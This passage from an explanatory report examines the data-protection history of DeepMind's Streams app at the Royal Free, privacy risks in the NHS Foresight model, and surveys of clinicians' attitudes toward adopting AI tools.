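Streams' alerts came from a fixed NHS rule and involved no machine learning, although people often describe Streams as an early medical AI. The rule compares a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, with earlier results. It raises an alert if the level has risen to at least one and a half times the patient's usual value, with more serious grades at two and three times. A patient whose creatinine is normally 80 and is now 130 would trigger the lowest grade. In 2014 NHS England told hospitals to build this rule into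 their laboratory systems. DeepMind later developed a machine-learning model that predicts kidney injury up to two days ahead, but it trained that model on the records of American veterans, and Streams did not use it.

The Royal Free began sending identifiable patient records to DeepMind in late 2015, more than a year before staff used Streams on the wards. The records covered about 1.6 million patients. New Scientist revealed the extent of the sharing in April 2016, reporting that the data went back five years and included HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions. The kidney rule uses at most one year of past data. Streams also let staff view a patient's history, which may explain some of the additional data, but most of the 1.6 million patients would never have needed a kidney alert.

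The hospital argued that it was sharing the data for patients' direct care, for which the health service normally relies on implied consent. A patient who goes to hospital with chest pain, for example, implicitly agrees that the laboratory can test her blood. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner rejected this argument for the testing phase and found that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, the hospital had not told them enough about it, and testing an app's safety did not justify processing so many records. The commissioner did not fine the hospital but required it to establish a proper legal basis for any further trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital was by then using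 Streams lawfully.

### What the app's users reported

Staff who used Streams mostly liked it. The hospital announced in early 2017 that nurses were saving up to two hours a day, because they no longer had to search several computer systems for results. In later interviews, members of the kidney response team valued having blood results on their phones and reaching patients sooner, although some worried about the extra work the alerts created.

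The measured benefits were smaller. A 2019 evaluation by Alistair Connell and colleagues compared patients treated after the app's introduction with earlier patients at the same hospital and with patients at another hospital that didn't have it. Staff recognized kidney injury faster, but there was no step change in survival or in the share of patients whose kidney function recovered, and the differences from the other hospital were not statistically significant. Several of the researchers were paid advisers to DeepMind, which makes the modest result more credible.

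Nurses' approval of Streams was good evidence that it saved them time and weak evidence that it helped patients' kidneys, but it had no bearing on whether the hospital could lawfully send 1.6 million records to an outside company. The finding against the hospital would have been the same if Streams had been useless. GPs would still have had grounds to complain about Foresight if it had proved remarkably accurate, though they might have had a harder time persuading the public.

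The lawsuit over Streams ended without settling whether DeepMind had wronged patients. Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the hospital had transferred. Everyone represented in such a claim must have the same interest, so the court could consider only what was true of all of them. Some records contained very little, and some patients might have made their illness public themselves. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 because Prismall could not show that every member of the group had a realistic case, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. A regulator's finding against a hospital may therefore lead to no compensation for any patient.

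In 2018 DeepMind, which had promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, announced that the Streams team would move into Google. The companies said that hospitals still controlled the data, but critics considered the promise broken. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the app. A hospital can forbid particular uses of its data by contract, but it has little say over who later owns the contractor.

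### Removing names

De-identification replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, so researchers can link one person's records without knowing who the person is. Streams did not use it, because a nurse responding to an alert needs the patient's name. De-identification was the main reason for treating the records used in Foresight as safe to use.

The remaining details can still identify someone. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. The data keeps the dates she gave birth, and few other women, if any, will share all of them. Foresight's records cover about 1,890 days, which allows roughly 350 million possible sets of three dates even if births have to be at least ten months apart. That is far more than the number of mothers. Someone who knew the children's birthdays could therefore probably find her record, including her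 prescriptions and any mental health care.

Data of this kind are pseudonymous, and under the ICO's guidance pseudonymised data are still personal. A minister who praised Foresight at its launch called the data "anonymised", which implies more protection than de-identification can provide. Removing more detail, such as by giving only the year of each birth, would reduce the risk of re-identification, but it would also make the model worse because Foresight learns from the order and spacing of events.

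### Secure environments and the model itself

A secure research environment limits who can search for that mother. Approved researchers work under supervision, and NHS staff check results before they leave. These controls protect patients, and nobody has reported that an outsider obtained records through Foresight. Patients are still exposed to people with legitimate access, including those who run the system. NHS England disclosed in 2026 that three engineers from the software company Palantir had administrative access to a different NHS data platform, and that 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access.

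The trained model is a harder problem because a generative model can memorize unusual sequences and reproduce them when given the beginning. Researchers can test for this by entering part of a patient's unusual history and checking whether the model completes it more accurately than one trained without that patient's data. In its complaint, medConfidential objected that the team had not assessed how it would show that the model contained no personal data. As of July 2025, the group understood that the model was still in a locked folder inside the environment.

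If Foresight stays inside NHS England's secure environment, patients' details are fairly safe, but no clinic can use it. If a hospital receives a copy, the environment no longer protects whatever the model has memorized. NHS England could avoid giving out copies by keeping the model inside and letting hospitals send in one patient's history at a time. But each request would carry a real patient's record into a central system, and someone could still try to extract memorized histories by querying the model. Access limits and the memorization tests would then matter as much as the secure environment does now.

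### Consent and opting out

English patients can object to some uses of their records in two ways. A GP opt-out, registered at the surgery, stops a patient's GP records from leaving the practice for research and planning. A national opt-out covers confidential information across the health service, but generally not data that the NHS considers unidentifiable.

That classification affected whose records Foresight could use. medConfidential says the pandemic dataset excluded patients with a GP opt-out. But its *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a reformatted copy of the official register, shows that opt-outs did not apply to the programme's data because the "data flow is not identifiable". A patient who had used the national opt-out could therefore be among the 57 million. Even a GP opt-out would not have kept a patient's hospital records out.

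Opting out also works poorly after training. Deleting a patient's record from the dataset doesn't change the trained model, and the only sure way to remove that patient's influence is to retrain the model without the record. Asking everyone for consent first would avoid this, but 57 million people will not all answer, and those who do may be healthier, better educated or more trusting than the rest.

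Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the BMA said it would support GPs in reminding patients of their opt-out rights if it saw evidence of improper data use. Large numbers of opt-outs can also create bias. If mistrustful patients were concentrated in a few communities, a model would have fewer of their records to learn from and might predict badly for them. This risk is a reason to earn permission before training rather than to ignore objections. People also vary in how much they mind their data being used, and privacy hardly came up in the glioblastoma interviews.

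### Taking the program to the data

Local processing means running software where the records are stored, without moving them. OpenSAFELY, a research platform for English GP records, works roughly this way. Researchers write their analysis on dummy data, the platform runs it where the GP records are stored, and the researchers receive only summary results. In June 2025, OpenSAFELY's board worried that people would confuse the platform with Foresight. According to OpenSAFELY (2025), the board asked NHS England to make clear that the two were unrelated, and pointed to OpenSAFELY's public code and GPs' control over the data.

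This would have removed much of the trouble with Streams. The hospital's own laboratory system could do the kidney rule's simple arithmetic on blood results, and only patients with alerts needed to appear on phones. Training a model as large as Foresight this way is far more difficult, because it needs powerful processors where the data is held, and each person's records from many providers must be linked.

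Processing data locally does not settle whether a use is permitted. Foresight's data never left the health service's control, but the GPs still objected. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers must also protect those computers, which many hospitals do not do especially well.

### Patient details in public chatbots

These safeguards apply to projects with contracts and approval boards. A doctor who pastes a referral letter into a public chatbot bypasses all of them. The text goes to the chatbot company's servers, usually without an agreement between the company and the doctor's employer. Depending on the product and its settings, the company may store the text or use it for training. Deleting the patient's name first helps only a little if the letter describes a 41-year-old teacher with a rare muscle disease, because those details may be enough to identify the patient.

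The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, reports that more than one in four GPs use AI at work and that national policy is failing to keep up. We can't tell from this how many of them enter patients' details, since they could be using AI for anything from taking notes with an approved tool to looking up a drug dose. The security company Netskope, which monitors traffic on its customers' networks, has more direct evidence. Its 2025 report on healthcare found that about four in five breaches of data policy involved regulated health data, and that roughly seven in ten staff who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts. The report covers all staff, not only clinicians, and the breaches include uploads to ordinary online storage. Netskope also sells software to block such uploads, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The use of personal accounts is still worrying,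 because a hospital can't check what staff type into them.

Personal validation does not protect patients' privacy. A doctor who finds that a chatbot's summaries match her own reading of the notes will probably trust it more and enter more patients' details. A mistake in a summary may show up in the patient's care, but she usually gets no sign of a privacy breach.

The government's December answer, *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), cites NHS guidance on the lawful use of AI that the ICO and the National Data Guardian's office helped to review. Guidance probably works better when staff also have an approved tool that is as convenient as a public chatbot. A hospital can buy a chatbot under a contract that forbids the company from training on the hospital's data and limits how long the company can keep it. As with Streams, the hospital would have to tell patients what it was doing and check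 that the company kept to the contract.

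## What clinicians say they need before adopting a tool

The American Medical Association, the largest organization of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those surveyed, 88% said that validation of a tool's safety and efficacy was important to adopting it, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. A hospital could give physicians this kind of assurance with a properly contracted chatbot. Physicians gave similar answers in 2023 and 2024, but the share who used AI nearly doubled over the three surveys, so their stated needs seem to be a weak guide to what they adopt.

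### How many physicians use AI

The AMA asked physicians which of 17 listed uses of AI, if any, they currently incorporated into their practice. In 2026, 72% named at least one, 19% reported none, and 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The AMA adds the unsure physicians to the users and reports that 81% have "any awareness or use of AI". O'Reilly (2026), in the AMA news article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, omits "awareness", calls the 81% a "use rate" and says it has more than doubled since 2023.

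The 2023 figure of 38% covered only physicians who named a use, because "unsure" was not yet a possible answer, so the fair comparison is with 72%. In the table, the 2023 figures come from AMA (2023) and most of the 2024 figures come from *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a presentation by an AMA vice president. The presentation gives the share of users in 2024 as 66%, so it also counts physicians who were unsure.

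| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure | not offered | 18% | 9% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 5% | 9% | 19% |
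| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Even the 72% is uncertain, because it counts only the 1,342 physicians who answered the question. If none of the other 350 used AI, the true figure would be 57%, still well above 38%. The AMA also included partly completed questionnaires for the first time and added two uses to the list.

Most of the growth came from reading and paperwork. Use for research summaries rose by 33 percentage points in three years, while use for diagnosis rose by six. Use for predicting health risks and treatment outcomes, the category closest to a sepsis alert, was 8% in 2023. The AMA gives no figure for 2026. Among physicians who considered such predictions relevant to their practice, 41% already used them or expected to by the end of the year.

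Some physicians probably use risk predictions without counting them as AI, for example when a prediction appears as a coloured circle on the patient list. In 2024, 32% of physicians were certain that they used AI tools for clinical work, 26% were certain that they did not, and the remaining 42% weren't sure.

Company figures need the same care. OpenEvidence, which makes a tool that answers doctors' medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily, and O'Reilly repeats this figure. In the AMA's survey, only 39% used AI of any kind to summarize research, so the company's estimate is probably too high.

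### What physicians rate as important

The AMA asked physicians to rate 21 factors that might help them adopt AI tools, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), and counted a 4 or 5 as "important". Most physicians rated 19 of the 21 as important. The table shows some of them, with a dash where the AMA's reports and slides give no figure.

| Rated important | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
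| A trusted entity has validated safety and efficacy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| The practice and the records vendor assure data privacy | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| The physician is not liable for the model's errors | 87% | 82% | – |
| The physician feels that bias has been addressed | 68% | – | – |
| Leaders in the practice or specialty recommend it | 49% | – | 48% |
| Other physicians they know use it | 46% | – | 44% |

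In 2026, validation came out two points ahead of privacy, but more physicians gave privacy the top score (70%, versus 66% for validation), so the order depends on which scores are counted. Physicians want someone else to vouch for the tool on both. This makes sense, because doctors can't check privacy by treating patients and can learn little about a model's accuracy from a few dozen alerts.

In 2026, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patients' privacy when using AI tools that their institution did not provide or sponsor, compared with 42% for tools that it did. But Netskope found that most health care staff who use generative AI at work do so through personal accounts, so many clinicians probably use tools they have doubts about.

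Bias ranked 14th of 18 factors in 2023. The 2026 report gives no result for it, although the questionnaire covered AI's effect on equity. The 2023 wording, "I feel that bias in the model has been addressed", is a weak test because a confident salesperson could persuade a physician to agree with it. When the AMA asked the same physicians what information about a tool would be useful, 73% chose information identifying bias. Only 62% wanted to know about the training data, the lowest share for any of the 15 kinds of information, although it is hard to judge whether a model is biased without knowing whose records it learned from. The low ranking matters because clinicians are unlikely to notice bias by using a tool, as the chest X-ray trial with deliberately biased models showed.

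When physicians were asked in 2026 to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption, 31% put clear rules on liability first. In 2024, 47% put more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA first, according to Henry (2025), in *How to ease physician concerns about health AI*, but that list had only five actions and did not include liability rules. Physicians may have cared just as much about liability in 2024, when 82% said it was important not to be liable for a model's errors.

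Physicians seem less demanding about evidence when they have to choose between kinds of help. When physicians were asked in 2026 to pick the two things that would help them most in evaluating or introducing a tool, 33% picked clinical evidence and 25% picked a step-by-step guide. The AMA calls peer-reviewed research the "gold-standard" because half of the physicians asked look for it when deciding whether to use a tool. However, only 422 physicians answered that question, and they were apparently the same third who had already picked clinical evidence.

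### Their own judgement first

Physicians in the AMA survey worried more about other people losing skills because of AI than about losing their own. In 2026, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause today's students and residents to lose skills, 40% had this concern about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. Trainees may well be at greater risk, but physicians cannot, on average, be at less risk than their colleagues.

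Li, de Mestral and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Canadian vascular surgeons toward artificial intelligence and machine learning*, sent a questionnaire to 162 surgeons in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 50 who replied, half rated their knowledge of AI as poor or very poor.

| Would encourage the surgeon to use a model | Important or very important |
| --- | --- |
| Improves efficiency | 88% |
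| Predicts accurately | 84% |
| Easy to use | 84% |
| Validated for a patient population | 78% |
| Not biased | 78% |
| Performs better than clinicians | 62% |

The gap between efficiency and accuracy is two of the 50 surgeons. The last row is more interesting because a model that is as good as surgeons but makes different mistakes could still improve their decisions. A surgeon who insists on a better model might turn it down.

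When asked separately about their worries, 42% of the surgeons were concerned about errors that harm patients and 42% about bias. Nearly twice as many called the absence of bias important, so the result depends heavily on which question is asked.

Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Of these, 48 said it was important that an AI tool agree with their clinical judgement, and 50 said it was important that it improve patient outcomes. One nurse said in an interview, "I only trust AI 50%. I still go through the reasoning myself".

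The Emory clinicians trusted AI less for sicker patients. Three quarters would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, but only 47% for a patient who was deteriorating and 44% for one who was critically ill. That is understandable, since mistakes can do more harm to sicker patients. But when five doctors and other prescribers worked through an imaginary case of septic shock, they were sceptical of AI for the routine first steps and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they saw little need for help with steps that already follow a protocol, but five people are too few to tell.

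All 57 clinicians rated transparency as important, but eight of the 11 interviewed preferred a version of an alert that did not mention AI. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a change to the patient's fluids over one that made the change and left them to undo it. Darla and colleagues point out that the alerts clinicians like may work less well, because optional alerts are easier to miss. They also warn against reading much into these choices, because the versions differed in several ways at once and came from a trial in which some of the researchers were involved.

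The AIME-Frail tool scores hospital patients' risk of harm from their medicines, based on factors such as high-risk drugs, frailty and length of stay, so that pharmacists know whose medicines to review first. In an earlier evaluation, its effect was limited because pharmacists did not use it enough. For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) then interviewed 11 pharmacists, six doctors and five informatics specialists at three hospitals in Queensland, Australia. The interviewees wanted such tools to support their judgement without replacing it, and to let them override the scores.

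They also saw frequent overrides as a sign that a tool did not fit clinical practice. That holds only if clinicians are usually right when they disagree with the tool. At City of Hope, overrides would have counted against the model even though its forecasts were usually better when the two disagreed. A hospital that records overrides should also record what happened to the patients.

The interviewees had heard AIME-Frail described but had not seen a working version, and several found it hard to comment. Their answers indicate what people expect of such a tool, but can't explain why pharmacists in the earlier evaluation neglected it.

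### Why stated concerns predict use poorly

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of physicians who called privacy assurances important stayed between 85% and 87%, while the share who used AI rose from 38% to 72%. The AMA's figures don't show whether hospitals provided the assurances or physicians went ahead without them. The questions also covered AI tools in general, though a physician may insist on validation for a program that reads scans but not for one that drafts letters.

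A hospital learns almost nothing about whether a physician uses AI from hearing that the physician wants validation, because almost all physicians want it. Suppose the same physicians answered both questions, and 88% call validation important and 72% use AI. Then at least 60% do both (88 + 72 − 100) and at most 72% do. Between 68% and 82% of those who call validation important therefore use AI, compared with 72% of all physicians.

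Clinicians may also misjudge what influences them. Fewer than half of the physicians in the AMA's survey thought it important that leaders or other physicians they knew supported a tool. But users of TREWS and CONCERN said that colleagues' recommendations and stories had swayed them.

Most respondents to these surveys are volunteers. Of the 50 Canadian surgeons who replied, 21 (42%) were concerned about bias, but another 112 did not reply, so the share among all 162 could be anywhere from 13% to 82%. The AMA does not report a response rate, and the Emory researchers could not calculate one because they recruited partly through flyers and word of mouth. Clinicians interested in AI seem more likely to reply, and are probably also more likely to use it.

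Clinicians often do not choose the tools they use. In 2024, 29% of physicians told the AMA they had no influence on technology decisions in their practice, and another 36% said others considered their opinion but they had no direct influence. Together, the two groups made up 65% of physicians, up from 52% a year earlier. In 2026, 55% of physicians wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI tools, and 30% wanted to be responsible for adopting them.

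Once a hospital has installed a tool, doctors who object to it can still ignore it, so their objections may affect reliance more than adoption. Lozovatsky reports that 74% of physicians thought it very or extremely important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools. The largest group, 43%, preferred to have the tool switched on by default with a right to opt out. A hospital that did this could count nearly all its doctors as users, including those who have serious doubts but have not opted out.

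The best test would be to ask clinicians about their concerns before a tool arrives and then track how they use it. No published study appears to have done this. The Emory survey comes closest, because it covered both attitudes and past use. Of the 22 respondents who had already used AI in their work, 12 named lack of trust in its recommendations as a barrier. Users had slightly lower odds than non-users of trusting AI for a stable patient (odds ratio 0.79), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 2.69, so users could have been much less or much more trusting. The survey was also conducted at a single point in time and relied on clinicians' reports of their own use.

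The TREWS logs linked doctors' responses to their recent experience with the tool, but the researchers did not report what the doctors had thought of it beforehand. Darla and colleagues suggest surveying the Emory clinicians again after the fluid alert comes into use. That would show whether their trust changed, but to learn whether their original doubts affected what they did, the researchers would also need to link each person's answers to the alert log. Asking clinicians to rank their concerns would also help, because if they rate nearly everything "important", their answers differ too little to compare with the log.
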